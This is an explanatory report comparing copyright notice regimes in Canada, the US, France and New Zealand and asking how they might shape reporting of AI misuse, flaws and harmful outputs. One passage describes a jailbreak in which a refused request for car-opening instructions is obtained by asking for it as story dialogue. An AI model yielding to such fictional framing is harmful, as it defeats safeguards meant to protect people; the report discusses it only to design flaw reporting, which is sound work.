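# Notice regimes as a design for reporting AI misuse, jailbreaks and harmful outputs

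## What a notice regime is and what people report to AI companies

A notice regime is a set of rules under which an outsider can tell an intermediary about wrongdoing by one of its users. An intermediary is a company that carries, stores or finds other people's material, such as an internet service provider, a video site or a search engine. The rules determine who may complain, what the complaint must contain, and whether the company must then pass it on, remove something or act against the user. Copyright owners have relied on such rules since the late 1990s and now use them to report billions of web addresses a year.

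People also write to AI companies about images a model has produced, tricks that defeat a model's safeguards, and other people who use a chatbot to do harm. Few laws govern what happens next. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that had adopted mandates for reporting AI incidents by July 2025, and the EU's had not yet taken effect. Anyone designing a notice regime for AI therefore has to draw on other fields, of which copyright has the most measurements. Findings about pirated films may not apply to chatbots, so each borrowed finding needs its own argument for why it carries over.

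### The parties and the stages

Suppose a photographer finds her picture on a web forum and writes to the company that hosts it. She is the sender, the host is the intermediary, and the forum member who posted the picture is the accused user. The state, the fourth party, writes the rules and usually offers the host a liability shield, which protects it from being sued over users' acts if it handles notices as the law requires. Angelopoulos and Smet, in *Notice-and-Fair-Balance*, describe the result as a clash between the rights of the other three: the victim's copyright or reputation, the host's freedom to do business, and the user's free expression and privacy. They argue that the state has to strike the balance itself, because a host left to invent the rules cannot know what a court will later call reasonable.

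The sender of a notice need not be the victim. Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process* that many organisations can file notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms, without consulting the person harmed. The Act is also a good example of the stages of a regime (intake, check, response, reply, record and a penalty for misuse), because it has rules for nearly all of them.

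The first stage of a notice regime is intake. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), a host must give people an electronic form where they can explain why the material is illegal, state exactly where it is, leave a name and email address, and declare that they believe the notice is accurate. People who report sexual offences against children may leave out their name. The host then confirms receipt. These details matter because a company can cut its workload by making it hard to complain. According to Husovec, some companies used to cap the number of notices from one internet address, which the Act now forbids.

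Then a person or software has to check the claim. Under the Act, a notice can expose the host to liability only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The photographer would have to explain that the picture is protected, that she owns the rights, and that no licence or exception covers the forum's use of it. Checking also involves triage, or sorting reports by urgency and credibility. Platforms must deal first with notices from trusted flaggers, bodies that a national regulator has vetted for expertise and accuracy. Husovec traces this priority to a fault in the earlier rules, which treated all notices equally, so senders gained more from sending many notices than from preparing them carefully.

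After the response, which may be anything from a forwarded email to a closed account, the accused user needs a chance to reply, and it matters a lot whether that chance comes before or after removal. Under Japan's rules, as Angelopoulos and Smet describe them, it comes before. The host forwards the notice, waits a week, and removes the material if the user agrees or stays silent. In the EU, the user replies afterwards. The host sends the user a statement of reasons, and on all but the smallest platforms the user then has at least six months to complain for free. Software alone may not decide the complaint. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform, though the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. Under US copyright law, the user can send a formal reply called a counter-notice, which can get removed material restored.

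Later action on a notice depends on the records the intermediary keeps. When Canadian internet providers forward a copyright notice to a customer, they must keep a record of the customer's identity for six months, or up to a year if the copyright owner sues, so that a court can still order them to disclose the name.

The last part of a notice regime is the penalty for misuse. Article 23 of the EU Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. It also requires them to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal material. "Frequently" and "manifestly" set a high bar, so someone who files one careless notice, or many that are wrong but arguable, faces no penalty under this article.

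### Three responses

The mildest response is notice-and-notice, in which the intermediary forwards the notice to the user concerned and keeps a record, but removes nothing and sanctions no one. ISED's *Notices to Canadian Internet subscribers*, a guide from Canada's federal innovation department, tells recipients that they need not answer and that a notice does not prove infringement, which only a court can determine. The intermediary therefore has to check only the notice's form, not whether its claim is true.

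Under notice-and-takedown, the intermediary removes or blocks the reported material, usually to keep its liability shield. The sender gets a quick result without going to court. But the decision falls to a private company with a stake in the outcome, since wrongly keeping a picture may bring a lawsuit, while wrongly removing it does the company little harm. Angelopoulos and Smet expect a prudent company to comply without asking many questions, and copyright owners to send dubious notices because each one costs them almost nothing.

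Graduated response, or "three strikes", targets the user rather than the material. Repeated notices against one user lead first to warnings and then to sanctions, such as suspension of their internet connection. A study for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, lists advantages claimed by the content industries, including speed, low cost and educational value. The problems it lists are weak due process, mistakes, and harm to third parties such as people who offer free open wireless access. Because each notice counts towards a sanction, the harm from a mistaken one may not appear until months later.

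Legislators have tried other steps between these, including removal only on a court's order and "stay-down" duties to keep deleted material from coming back. Angelopoulos and Smet choose among them by considering how grave the harm is and how easily a private company can verify the wrong. A single copyright infringement usually does limited harm, and proving it depends on licences and exceptions that the host cannot see, so they assign copyright notice-and-notice. Racist hate speech is graver and often easier to recognise, so they assign it takedown. They reserve automatic removal for images of child sexual abuse, which are the gravest and among the easiest to identify. Neither criterion is specific to copyright, so both are useful for AI.

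### Why the evidence comes from copyright

Erickson and Kretschmer (2019), in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, reviewed studies of notice-and-takedown from 1998 to 2018. They give two reasons why copyright dominates these studies. First, Google handles copyright notices from every country under the procedure in the US statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which made that procedure a global standard. Second, copyright affects far more of what ordinary users do online than defamation or obscenity law does. Researchers also had copyright notices to study, because since 2001 a public database, first named Chilling Effects and now Lumen, has collected notices that companies received.

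Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to an early study in that review. *A DMCA “Bot War”*, an article on the piracy news site TorrentFreak, reports that rights holders sent Google Search more than five billion web addresses in 2025, bringing the total since the count began to more than 15.8 billion. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of the 2025 reports. This concentration limits the analogy with AI, because the copyright record mostly covers professional senders with software, while the typical sender of an AI report may be a parent or a neighbour who files only one.

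Three measures make it possible to compare regimes. The first is the false-notice rate, the share of notices whose claim is wrong. Studies often count two related categories that should be kept separate: questionable notices, whose validity is in doubt, and abusive notices, which the sender knows to be wrong or sends for some other purpose. The false-notice rate also differs from the share of notices a company refuses. Microsoft's *Copyright removal requests* shows that its search engine Bing accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million addresses reported in the first half of 2026, and Google took no action on roughly 3% of those it received in 2025. A company that approves most requests automatically will approve wrong ones too, so these figures measure the company's behaviour and are weak evidence of the senders' accuracy. Even a low false-notice rate can mean many errors at this scale, since 1%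 of five billion reports a year would be 50 million.

The chilling effect is lawful conduct that people give up for fear of a notice or a sanction. It includes a teacher who stops posting film clips that the law allows her to use, but not a person who stops sharing pirated films after a warning, because the regime is meant to deter that. Researchers find the effect hard to measure because they have to count things that did not happen, either by asking people or by comparing those who received notices with similar people who did not.

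The third measure is who bears the burden. It can fall on the sender who finds the problem and writes it up, the intermediary that processes the notice, the accused user who has to answer it, or the public that pays for regulators and courts. A change of rules can shift the burden without reducing it. For example, a platform that makes its complaint form tedious saves its own staff time but takes up more of the senders' time.

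### Three kinds of AI report

Reports to AI companies differ in whom or what the sender is complaining about. A pupil who reports a fake nude image of her, made with an AI tool and going round her school, is complaining about a harmful output. She can point to a copy of the image, and the company holding that copy can delete it without knowing who made it. This kind of report most resembles a copyright notice, in which a photographer can point to the web address of a copied photo. But the copies are often held by a messaging app or a social network, while the company whose model made the image holds none of them. Even if every copy were deleted, the tool could still make another.

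Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a locked car, gets a refusal, and then gets the full answer by asking for it as dialogue in a short story. This is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse, and a person who writes to the company about it is sending a flaw report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident, by contrast, is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The story trick can be reported before it has hurt anyone. Because the report is about the model, the company has no accused user to forward it to and no single item to take down. The remedy is to change the model or the filters around it, which affects every user at once.

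The third kind of report accuses a user of misuse. For example, a man becomes convinced that his neighbour is running a romance scam and that a chatbot is writing the messages. Such a report may be serious, since Wei and Heim include a $25.6 million financial scam among the harms to which general-purpose AI has contributed. It is also the hardest kind to check, because the neighbour's name may not match any account and the evidence is in private conversations that the man has never seen. The company can search its logs, but doing so on a stranger's word intrudes on someone who may have done nothing wrong, and a mistake could lead to that person losing their account or being visited by the police.

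One event can lead to all three kinds of report. If a boy uses a jailbreak to make the image of his classmate, the image, the weakness in the model and the boy each require a separate decision, possibly by different companies. Handling all three in one procedure is also risky, because flaw reports serve mainly learning and misuse reports mainly accountability. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in industries such as aviation and nuclear power rarely serve both aims, because the two require conflicting designs. People who fear a penalty keep quiet about what went wrong.

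### Providers and deployers

In this report, a provider develops an AI model and offers access to it, and a deployer builds a product on that model and deals with the end users. The EU's AI Act defines these terms differently: according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a business that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name can also be a provider, and a deployer is a person or body using an AI system under its own authority. The simpler definitions are more useful for notices because they identify which company knows the user.

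A travel agency might have a chat assistant on its website, built on a model from OpenAI. OpenAI is the provider and the agency is the deployer. A customer who gets an alarming response sees the agency's logo and may not know that OpenAI is involved. The agency knows the customer's login but cannot change the model, while OpenAI can change the model but sees only requests from the agency's account. The same model may also be available through several routes at once. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but most reporting forms then in use had a structured field only for the model's name.

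A report may therefore have to pass through the deployer to reach the provider. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to give their users an easy way to report problems, and to have a human monitor it. The provider, in turn, needs a way to act against one of the agency's customers without cutting off the rest. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a stable code for each end user that contains no personal information. If a deployer has not done so, OpenAI may respond to suspicious cybersecurity activity by temporarily revoking the whole organisation's access to the models concerned. One customer's conduct could then make the assistant unavailable to everyone.

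OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, already describes something that looks like graduated response. If an organisation's requests repeatedly cross a risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, usually for seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. For a high-confidence violation, it can block a single user's identifier instead. OpenAI's own monitoring triggers these steps without a notice from an outsider. Individuals have little chance to reply. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a travel agency's customer who is blocked by mistake cannot regain access under that identifier, even if the agency takes up the case.

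## Forwarding notices in Canada and removing material in the United States

Suppose a film studio finds two copies of its new film online. A man in Toronto is sharing one from his home computer over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a film also upload pieces of it to each other. A user has posted the other on a video site. The studio can send a notice about each copy. The outcome depends on whether Canadian or US law applies, and on whether the company that receives the notice stores the film or only transmits it.

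### A notice in Canada

The studio does not know the Toronto man's name, but it can find his IP address, the number his internet provider has assigned to his connection, because anyone sharing a film over BitTorrent can look up the addresses of others sharing it. The studio can also use the address to identify which provider to write to.

Section 41.25 of Canada's *Copyright Act* lists what the notice must contain. The studio must give its name and address, identify the film and state its rights in it. It must also give the IP address, the claimed infringement, and its date and time. It does not have to supply proof or swear that the claim is true. Since 2018 it may not ask for money, because some senders had used notices to demand settlements.

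The provider needs the date and time because the same IP address can belong to different customers on different days. The Act does not specify how the provider should match the address to a customer. In *Rogers Communications Inc. v. Voltage Pictures, LLC* (2018), a Supreme Court of Canada ruling on who pays for identifying subscribers, the majority held that the duty to forward a notice includes this matching and any checks needed to get it right. Justice Côté, who agreed with the outcome but not all of the reasoning, noted that some notices may still go to the wrong account holder.

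Section 41.26 of the *Copyright Act* then requires the provider to forward the notice electronically "as soon as feasible", with no fixed number of days. The provider must also tell the studio that it has done so, or explain why it could not. It must keep records of the customer's identity for six months, or for a year if the studio sues and tells the provider within those six months. If the provider neglects these duties, the studio can claim only damages of between $5,000 and $10,000 from it, and the provider does not become responsible for the film.

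A Canadian internet subscriber who is emailed a notice about a shared film can ignore it. The subscriber may not be the person who shared the film, since an account holder may be a parent, a landlord or a café owner. The Government of Canada tells consumers that one aim of the regime is to alert subscribers when other people are using their accounts to infringe copyright.

Forwarding notices is harder in practice than it appears from the Act. At a parliamentary hearing in 2018, transcribed in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #128 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Andy Kaplan-Myrth said that TekSavvy, an independent provider with just over 300,000 customers, was receiving thousands of notices a week from dozens of companies, in scores of different templates. Software could process fewer than half of them, those with a block of code in a Canadian standard format. An employee had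 to open each of the others and check that it had everything the Act requires. Many did not, because the senders had adapted American notices.

### Learning the subscriber's name

The man receives the notice, but the studio doesn't learn who he is. TekSavvy promises customers in *Third party copyright notices* that it will disclose their information to a copyright owner only if a court orders it to. A studio that wants to sue therefore has to ask for a Norwich order, named after a 1970s English case, which compels a third party to reveal what it knows about a suspected wrongdoer.

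The Supreme Court of Canada set out the test. The studio must have a genuine claim against the unknown person and must reasonably compensate the provider for its expenses. The provider must be more than an innocent bystander, and it must be the only practical source of the information. The public interest in disclosure must outweigh the subscriber's legitimate concern for privacy.

A judge can also limit what the provider hands over. The film companies in the Rogers case wanted all of a subscriber's contact and personal information, but the judge who first heard the request allowed them only the name and address. This protection matters more when the sender has many targets. The companies said they eventually hoped to bring one "reverse" class action against about 55,000 people they could not yet name.

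Even with a subscriber's name, the studio has to prove its case. Sarraj (2024), in *Will “Notice and Notice” Survive*, describes a later lawsuit, *Voltage Holdings, LLC v. Doe #1*, in which a copyright owner asked the court to hold a subscriber liable based on the assertions in its notice. The Federal Court of Appeal refused, because linking a person to an IP address does not show that this person shared the film.

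### A notice in the United States

Section 512 of the US copyright statute deals best with problems like the second copy of the film, on the video site. Congress added the section in 1998 as part of the DMCA. It appears in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* and shields companies that store material for users from liability if they meet several conditions. One is that the site must name an agent to receive notices and give the agent's contact details to the US Copyright Office, which publishes a directory of agents.

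The studio writes to this agent. As in Canada, it must identify the film and say where the copy is. It must also sign the notice, give its contact details, and state that it believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. It must declare that the notice is accurate, but the penalty of perjury applies only to its statement that it is authorised to act for the owner. Someone who is hurt by the material but does not own the copyright cannot use the procedure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that a person who appears in a photograph but did not take it will usually have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy or revenge porn.

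A notice that leaves out most of these elements has no effect on the site's legal position. But if it identifies the film, the location and the sender, and lacks only something like the signature, the site has to contact the sender or take other reasonable steps to get a proper notice. Otherwise a court may count the faulty notice as a sign that the site knew about the infringement.

Once it has a valid notice, the site must act "expeditiously" to remove the film or block access to it. The statute does not define this in hours or days, but the U.S. Copyright Office advises that large companies should expect to move faster than small ones. The site must then promptly tell the member that it has done so.

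If the member thinks this was a mistake, perhaps because he has a licence, he can send a counter-notice. He must identify what the site removed and where it was, and state under penalty of perjury that he believes in good faith that the removal was due to a mistake or misidentification. He must also give his name, address and telephone number, and agree that a US federal court can hear a case against him. The site sends the studio a copy, which reveals the member's identity if he has been posting under a pseudonym.

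The site must put the film back 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the studio first tells the site that it has gone to court to stop the member. Sarraj notes that this delay can do great harm when the material is news or political activism. A campaign video removed a week before an election would come back after the vote, even if the member replied within the hour.

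A US copyright owner can also learn the member's name more easily than a Canadian one. The owner files a copy of its notice with the clerk of a federal district court, with a sworn statement that it wants the name only to protect its copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue a subpoena, and the site must then identify the member as far as it can. A Canadian judge would first weigh the member's privacy against the owner's claim, but the US clerk issues the subpoena without that review.

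### Why a US host removes first

Strictly speaking, section 512 does not impose a duty to take down material, although Sarraj writes that it does. The U.S. Copyright Office describes compliance as voluntary. A site that ignores the studio's notice breaks no rule by doing so, but it loses the section's protection for that film. The studio can then sue the site for damages over what its member did, though it would still have to prove that the site is responsible under copyright law.

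The media company Viacom sued YouTube for more than $1 billion over clips that YouTube's users had posted. As Sarraj recounts, the district court eventually ruled for YouTube, relying on the fact that Viacom had never sent notices about the 63,060 clips in dispute. Section 512 did not require YouTube to look for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as part of a bargain, under which the service need not monitor its users but must act when a copyright owner sends a proper notice. Until a notice arrives, the site can usually say that it did not know about the clip, but afterwards it has to remove the clip or risk a lawsuit.

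The site takes almost no legal risk by removing the clip, even when the notice is wrong. Section 512 protects a site from claims over material that it removed in good faith, "regardless of whether the material or activity is ultimately determined to be infringing". To keep this protection against claims from its own member, the site has to tell him about the removal and follow the counter-notice procedure. If it then restores the clip on schedule, the copyright owner cannot hold it liable for doing so. A site that follows every step is protected from both parties without having to decide who is right.

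Suppose, for example, that a video earns the site $1 a year in advertising, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $10,000. Even if the site is 99% sure that the video is lawful, the expected cost of keeping it up is $100. Paying a lawyer to make certain would cost more than the video will ever earn. The site therefore has good reason to remove even a video it believes is probably lawful, and the more videos it hosts, the less any one of them is worth defending. A site may still resist if it cares about its reputation or a particular user, but it gains nothing under the statute by doing so.

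A court considers the merits only if the member files a counter-notice and the studio then sues. Until then, the studio's claim decides the matter and the member bears the loss.

### Why a Canadian host leaves the question to a court

Canada puts the burden on the copyright owner. Under section 31.1 of the *Copyright Act*, a company that stores material for users does not infringe copyright just by storing it. It loses this protection for an item if it knows a court has found that the user's copy or use of it infringes copyright. A Canadian video site that receives a notice from a studio must forward it to the member, but because the notice is not a court decision, the site gains no legal protection by also deleting the film. The film stays up unless the member takes it down, the site chooses to remove it under its own rules, or the studio goes to court.

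If the studio is right, it still has to pay for a lawsuit while the film remains available, and a new film may make most of its money in the weeks before a judge looks at the case. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that removal on notice is better for copyright owners, but it also noted the criticism that removal undermines the presumption of innocence and unnecessarily limits free expression. It described Parliament's choice as an attempt to balance the interests of owners, subscribers and intermediaries.

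Chwelos (2003), in *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Copyright Reform on Internet Service Providers*, compared the options for the Canadian government and interviewed five providers. The study found either system better than leaving the law unclear, because both would tell providers how to avoid liability. It concluded that providers and their customers would prefer forwarding, because customers would get a hearing before any material was removed and providers would avoid the "quasi-judicial" job of assessing notices.

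The rule about what a host is deemed to know matters as much as the rule about forwarding. Sarraj reports that a Canadian government consultation on online intermediaries raised the idea of treating a notice as proof that the host knows about the infringement. If Parliament adopted that idea, a Canadian host could be sued for leaving the film up, as a US host can. It would then have a strong reason to delete the film, even if its duty to forward the notice did not change. A regime that wants intermediaries to forward complaints and leave others to judge them therefore has to ensure that a complaint alone does not expose intermediaries to liability.

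### What each company can reach

A US host can respond to a notice by deleting a file, but the Toronto man's internet provider has no file to delete. The film is on his own computer, and the provider only carries pieces of it to other people. Deleting those pieces in transit would mean inspecting everything he sends. Short of that, the provider can pass on a message, close his account or block his access to an online location.

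US law distinguishes between services that transmit material, store it temporarily to speed up delivery, host it for users, or link to it. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that the last three must follow the notice-and-takedown procedure to keep their protection from copyright liability. Companies that only transmit material do not have to. If a copyright owner sues a transmitting company that has this protection, the court can order it to do little more than close an infringer's account or block a specific online location outside the United States. Internet access providers must also have a policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts, so notices about home users can still matter to these companies.

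If the Toronto man lived in Chicago, the studio's notice would not lead to a takedown. His access provider would have nothing to remove, and section 512 would not require it to forward the notice to him. Canada's rule requires both access providers and hosts to forward notices, which an access provider can do even when it has nothing to remove.

| Who receives the notice | Canada | United States |
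|---|---|---|
| Access provider | Forwards it to the customer and keeps records | Need not remove or forward anything, but must have a policy on repeat infringers |
| Host | Forwards it to the user and keeps records | Removes the material, tells the user, and restores it after a counter-notice unless the owner sues |
| Search engine | Must drop its stored copy within 30 days if the original has already gone, or lose some protection | Removes the link |

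The rule for search engines, in section 41.27 of the *Copyright Act*, is a small exception to Canada's general approach. Normally a copyright owner can get only an injunction against a search engine that keeps automatic copies of web pages. If the film is already gone from the original page and the owner sends a notice about the leftover copy, the search engine loses this protection after 30 days. It does not have to judge a dispute, because the material is already gone from its source.

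Deletion also has limits. A US site that deletes the film removes only one copy. The U.S. Copyright Office tells owners who find their work back online that the user may have sent a counter-notice, or that they may be looking at a different copy, which needs a new notice. A search engine that drops a link does not remove the page itself. Within those limits, though, deletion works immediately and does not depend on the user's cooperation. When a provider only forwards a notice, the film remains available unless the man in Toronto decides to stop.

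An AI company can be in either position, since it may or may not store the output that someone complains about. This part of the comparison depends on who holds the material the sender wants removed, not on anything specific to copyright.

### Does forwarding change what people do?

Forwarding works only by persuasion, so its value depends on how many people stop infringing after getting a notice. Canada should be a good place to measure this, because some of its largest internet providers had been forwarding notices voluntarily for about a decade by 2011, and the law has required it since 2 January 2015.

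In March 2011, members of a parliamentary committee asked three providers for evidence. *Rethinking notice and notice after C-32* (Sookman, 2011) reproduces much of the testimony. Telus's representative said the company did not track how many notices each customer received. It had only anecdotes, such as the parent who reads the notice, does not understand it and has a stern talk with a child. Bell's representative thought notices worked but had no figures to show it.

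Rogers had about 1.5 million internet customers and had processed 207,000 notices in 2010. About 5% of its customers had received one, or around 70,000 households according to its representative. Around 20,000 households had received a second notice, and about two thirds fewer had received a third notice. She thought that notices "put the fear of God" into people.

Geist (2011), in *Rogers Provides New Evidence on Effectiveness of Notice-and-Notice System*, took this as solid evidence that forwarding works. He argued that if only a third of recipients get a second notice, then 67% stop after the first, and if only a third of those get another, then 89% have stopped after two. He cited a similar finding from the Entertainment Software Association of Canada that 71% of recipients did not put an infringing file back on BitTorrent.

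Sookman, a copyright lawyer, replied that the figures count notices, not infringements. A household drops out of the figures if it stops sharing films or if it carries on without being caught. If notices had no effect and a firm monitoring BitTorrent had a one-in-three chance of spotting the same household again, a third of recipients would get a second notice and a third of those would get a third notice, which is the pattern Rogers reported. Some people might also have learned to hide their IP addresses. Sookman accepted that notices probably discourage some people, but objected that the data could not show how many.

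The Rogers figures do not add up, either. Seventy thousand first notices, 20,000 second notices and a third as many at each later step come to about 100,000, less than half of the 207,000 that Rogers said it had processed. Perhaps Rogers could not match many of the notices to a customer, or perhaps repeat recipients got more of them than its representative estimated. In the second case, more people ignored the notices than Geist's percentages suggest. The representative was giving a committee rough numbers from memory, so they are weak evidence.

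In the months after the law took effect, CEG TEK, an anti-piracy firm that was then the leading sender of notices in Canada, claimed that piracy had fallen on every provider it listed. Geist's *Canadian Piracy Rates Plummet as Industry Points to Effectiveness of Copyright Notice-and-Notice* gives the claimed falls as 69.6% at Bell, 54.0% at Telus, 52.1% at Shaw, 38.3% at TekSavvy and 14.9% at Rogers. Some US film companies were impressed enough to want American providers to copy the Canadian system.

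These drops are large, but nobody has explained how CEG TEK measured them. The firm earns its money from sending notices, so it had an interest in showing that they work. Some notices at the time also demanded settlements, which the law now forbids, and Geist concedes that these demands may account for part of the fall.

The differences between the providers are also hard to explain. The same law applied to all five, yet the claimed fall was more than four times as large at Bell as at Rogers. Earlier exposure to notices, which could have left fewer Rogers customers to persuade, does not seem to explain the gap, because Telus had been forwarding notices for nine years by 2011 and its claimed fall was 54%. Since the law did not introduce notices to customers who had never had them before, comparing the months before and after January 2015 cannot isolate the effect of a notice. Any difference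 may reflect a change in the number of notices, the wording of the letters, new legal ways to watch films, or the popularity of tools that hide an IP address.

Rogers itself had become more cautious by the 2018 hearing, which openparliament.ca records. Its representative said that five years earlier the company had defended the regime as a useful deterrent to BitTorrent downloads. Since then, illegal streaming had become the main way of getting pirated films and programmes, and about 15% of Canadian households were using set-top boxes preloaded for it. People who watch a stream do not share the film with other viewers, so monitoring firms cannot collect their addresses as they do on BitTorrent, and notices cannot reach them. The figures for BitTorrent could therefore fall while piracy as a whole stayed the same or rose.

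No study comparing people who received notices with similar people who did not has come to light, and neither has any government evaluation of the regime's effect on infringement. In 2011 Sookman asked for similar research, which would have followed households over time and compared notices both with no notices and with notices backed by a real penalty. Bell told the committee that it had received more than a million notices in 2010, too many to process them all. The households whose notices it never forwarded might have served as a comparison group if anyone had tracked them. The study by Chwelos dates from before the law and deals mainly with what it would cost providers. Canada's experience shows that a whole country can run a forwarding system, but not how much infringement the system prevents.

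Copyright owners and their supporters also object to the incentives that notices create. Sookman compares a notice without a penalty to a speed limit that the police never enforce. In Canada, an owner can still go to court for a name from the provider's records and then sue. But he argues that the prospect of a lawsuit had not deterred Canadians from sharing files, and that people who expect no penalty have little reason to stop. He suspects that the minority who ignore notices may also do a disproportionate share of the damage. Geist argues instead that if only a handful of households collect dozens of notices, owners can sue those few without needing to threaten tens of thousands of others with losing their internet connection.

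Neither of them had data on what a credible penalty would add. Sookman relied on economic reasoning and on a prediction by Australian appeal court judges, in a case against the provider iiNet, that notices were likely to work if providers could suspend customers who ignored them. France and South Korea had already passed laws of this kind, so researchers could test the prediction.

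## Three-strikes laws and their record

France adopted graduated response in 2009, so a studio's complaint about file-sharing there can end with a fine from a criminal court, the kind of penalty that Sookman thought the Canadian system lacked. A public authority counts what happens at each step.

### Two warnings and a prosecutor

Two 2009 laws created the French procedure and an authority, Hadopi, to run it. Arcom, the regulator for broadcasting and online services, took over in 2022. An IP address identifies a connection and not a person, which is a difficulty for Canadian copyright owners in court. French law avoids this difficulty by giving every subscriber a duty to make sure that nobody uses the connection to infringe copyright, so Arcom does not need to find out who in the household shared a film.

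*Protecting copyright from piracy*, a summary by France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, describes the French procedure. A trade body or another approved organisation reports an IP address to Arcom, which asks the internet provider for the subscriber's name and sends a first warning. If the same connection is reported again within six months, Arcom may send a second warning in a form that proves delivery, such as a registered letter. If it is reported once more within a year of the second warning, Arcom tells the subscriber that prosecution is possible and may refer the case to the public prosecutor.

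The usual charge is gross negligence, which means failing to secure the connection despite the warnings. Arcom's *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025), a study for the National Assembly, puts the maximum fine for an individual at €1,500. A subscriber who gets the letter about prosecution has 15 days to respond or ask for a hearing, and may bring a lawyer. If investigators find out who shared the film, that person can be charged with counterfeiting, which carries up to three years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

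Very few cases get that far. Arcom's study and Piracy Monitor's *France*, a summary of the regulator's annual report, give these numbers for 2024:

| Step | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Reports from copyright owners | 2.3 million |
| First warnings | 124,522 |
| Second warnings | 33,631 |
| Letters about possible prosecution | 3,765 |
| Cases sent to prosecutors | 1,610 |

Arcom sent about one letter for every 14 reports. Many reports may concern the same connection, but someone whose IP address a monitoring firm records still may not be told. For every 100 first warnings, Arcom sent 27 second warnings and referred slightly more than one case to a prosecutor. These counts do not cover exactly the same people, because a second warning in January 2024 would follow a first one from 2023.

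Arcom also learned of 999 outcomes from prosecutors and courts in 2024, up from 838 the year before. Nearly half were financial penalties. In the rest, prosecutors dropped the case or chose an alternative to prosecution. By comparison, nearly 125,000 subscribers received a first warning in 2024.

None of these people lost their internet connection. The first 2009 law would have let the authority suspend a subscriber's access, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, struck out that power before anyone used it. The Council held that going online had become part of free expression, so only a court could restrict it. Parliament then gave the power to judges. One court ordered a 15-day suspension in 2013, but the government abolished suspension as a penalty for negligence a few weeks later, so the best-known three-strikes law has operated without it for most of its life.

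### New Zealand's tribunal and the US alert system

New Zealand's scheme, in force since September 2011, has no public authority like Arcom. A copyright owner pays the internet provider to send the account holder up to three notices, at least 28 days apart. After the last notice, the owner can bring a claim to the Copyright Tribunal, which can award up to NZ$15,000. In its first decision, in January 2013, the Tribunal ordered a customer to pay a little over NZ$600 for sharing songs. The law would also let a court suspend an account for up to six months, but the government has not brought that part into force.

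The Tribunal presumes that each incident listed in a notice was an infringement unless the account holder gives evidence or reasons to doubt it. A Canadian court refused to let a copyright owner rely on its own notice in this way. New Zealand's presumption makes claims cheap to bring, but it puts the burden on an account holder who may not know what a flatmate or child did online several months earlier.

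The US film and music industries built a private version with five large internet providers, the Copyright Alert System, which ran from 2013 to January 2017. A subscriber could get up to six alerts. The early ones gave information, and the subscriber had to confirm having read the later ones. After the last alerts, a provider could slow the connection for a while or redirect the subscriber to a page about copyright, but the agreement did not require providers to disconnect anyone. Subscribers who thought an alert was wrong could pay $35 for an independent review and got the money back if they won. When the partners closed the system, the film industry's trade association said it had never been designed to deal with hard-core repeat infringers, the group Sookman had suspected of doing most of the damage.

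### Cox and its 32 terminations

Congress had already given American providers a reason to run their own strikes policies. A company qualifies for the protections in section 512 only if it has "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The condition, which Ochoa quotes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, covers access providers as well as hosts. The statute does not specify how many notices make someone a repeat infringer, or whether an unproven notice counts.

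Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, became the test case. A firm working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices over roughly two years, according to Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*. A summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, dates the notices to 2013 and 2014. Cox's penalties escalated from warnings to temporary suspensions to termination, but in that period it closed only 32 accounts for copyright infringement, about one for every 5,100 notices.

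Sony Music and other copyright owners sued Cox in 2018. In an earlier case, a court had decided that Cox lacked a reasonable policy on repeat infringers during these years, so Cox had no liability shield. In 2019 the jury awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 songs and other works (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*).

On appeal, the court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox was liable. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. A company can be vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it. Cox charged customers a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so the judges found no direct profit. But they upheld the contributory infringement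 verdict because Cox had kept supplying internet access to people it knew would use it to infringe.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that verdict on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas wrote that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. The copyright owners had to show that Cox intended the infringement, which required proof that Cox encouraged it or offered a service tailored to it. Internet access is not tailored to infringement because it has countless lawful uses. Sony had argued that the repeat-infringer condition would have no effect if providers had no obligation to close accounts. The Court answered that section 512 is only a defence and does not make anyone liable.

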